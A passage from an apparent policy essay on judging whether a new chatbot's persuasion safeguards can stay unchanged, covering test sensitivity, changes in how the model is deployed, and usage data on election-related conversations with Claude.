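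The sceptics have the better evidence on quiet mass persuasion by today's chatbots. Their evidence is much less informative about fraud, companionship or advice to powerful people, where the target is already in a long conversation and changing one person's mind can do great harm.

### When to leave safeguards unchanged

If the old model's safeguards were adequate, a flat score justifies keeping them unchanged for the new model when the upper limit on the gain is below a margin set in advance, the test detected both a weakened and a strengthened version of the model, and the new model will be used for much the same purposes as the old one.

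Developers should check most carefully whether the model will be used differently. If a new version of a chatbot has the same features, price and users, the developer can reasonably rely on the conversation test. But if the same model can now remember users for months or contact people on its own, the test covers only part of what it will do, and the developer needs a different experiment even if the conversation score hasn't changed.

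If a test lasting several weeks doesn't fit into the release schedule, the developer can release the model without the untested feature or limit the feature to settings where persuasion is unlikely to do serious harm. Small effects outside the laboratory don't justify skipping the test, because they partly reflect how people use chatbots now, which can change without a new model. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. If those shares rose tenfold, the developer would have a reason to review its safeguards even if its models had not changed.
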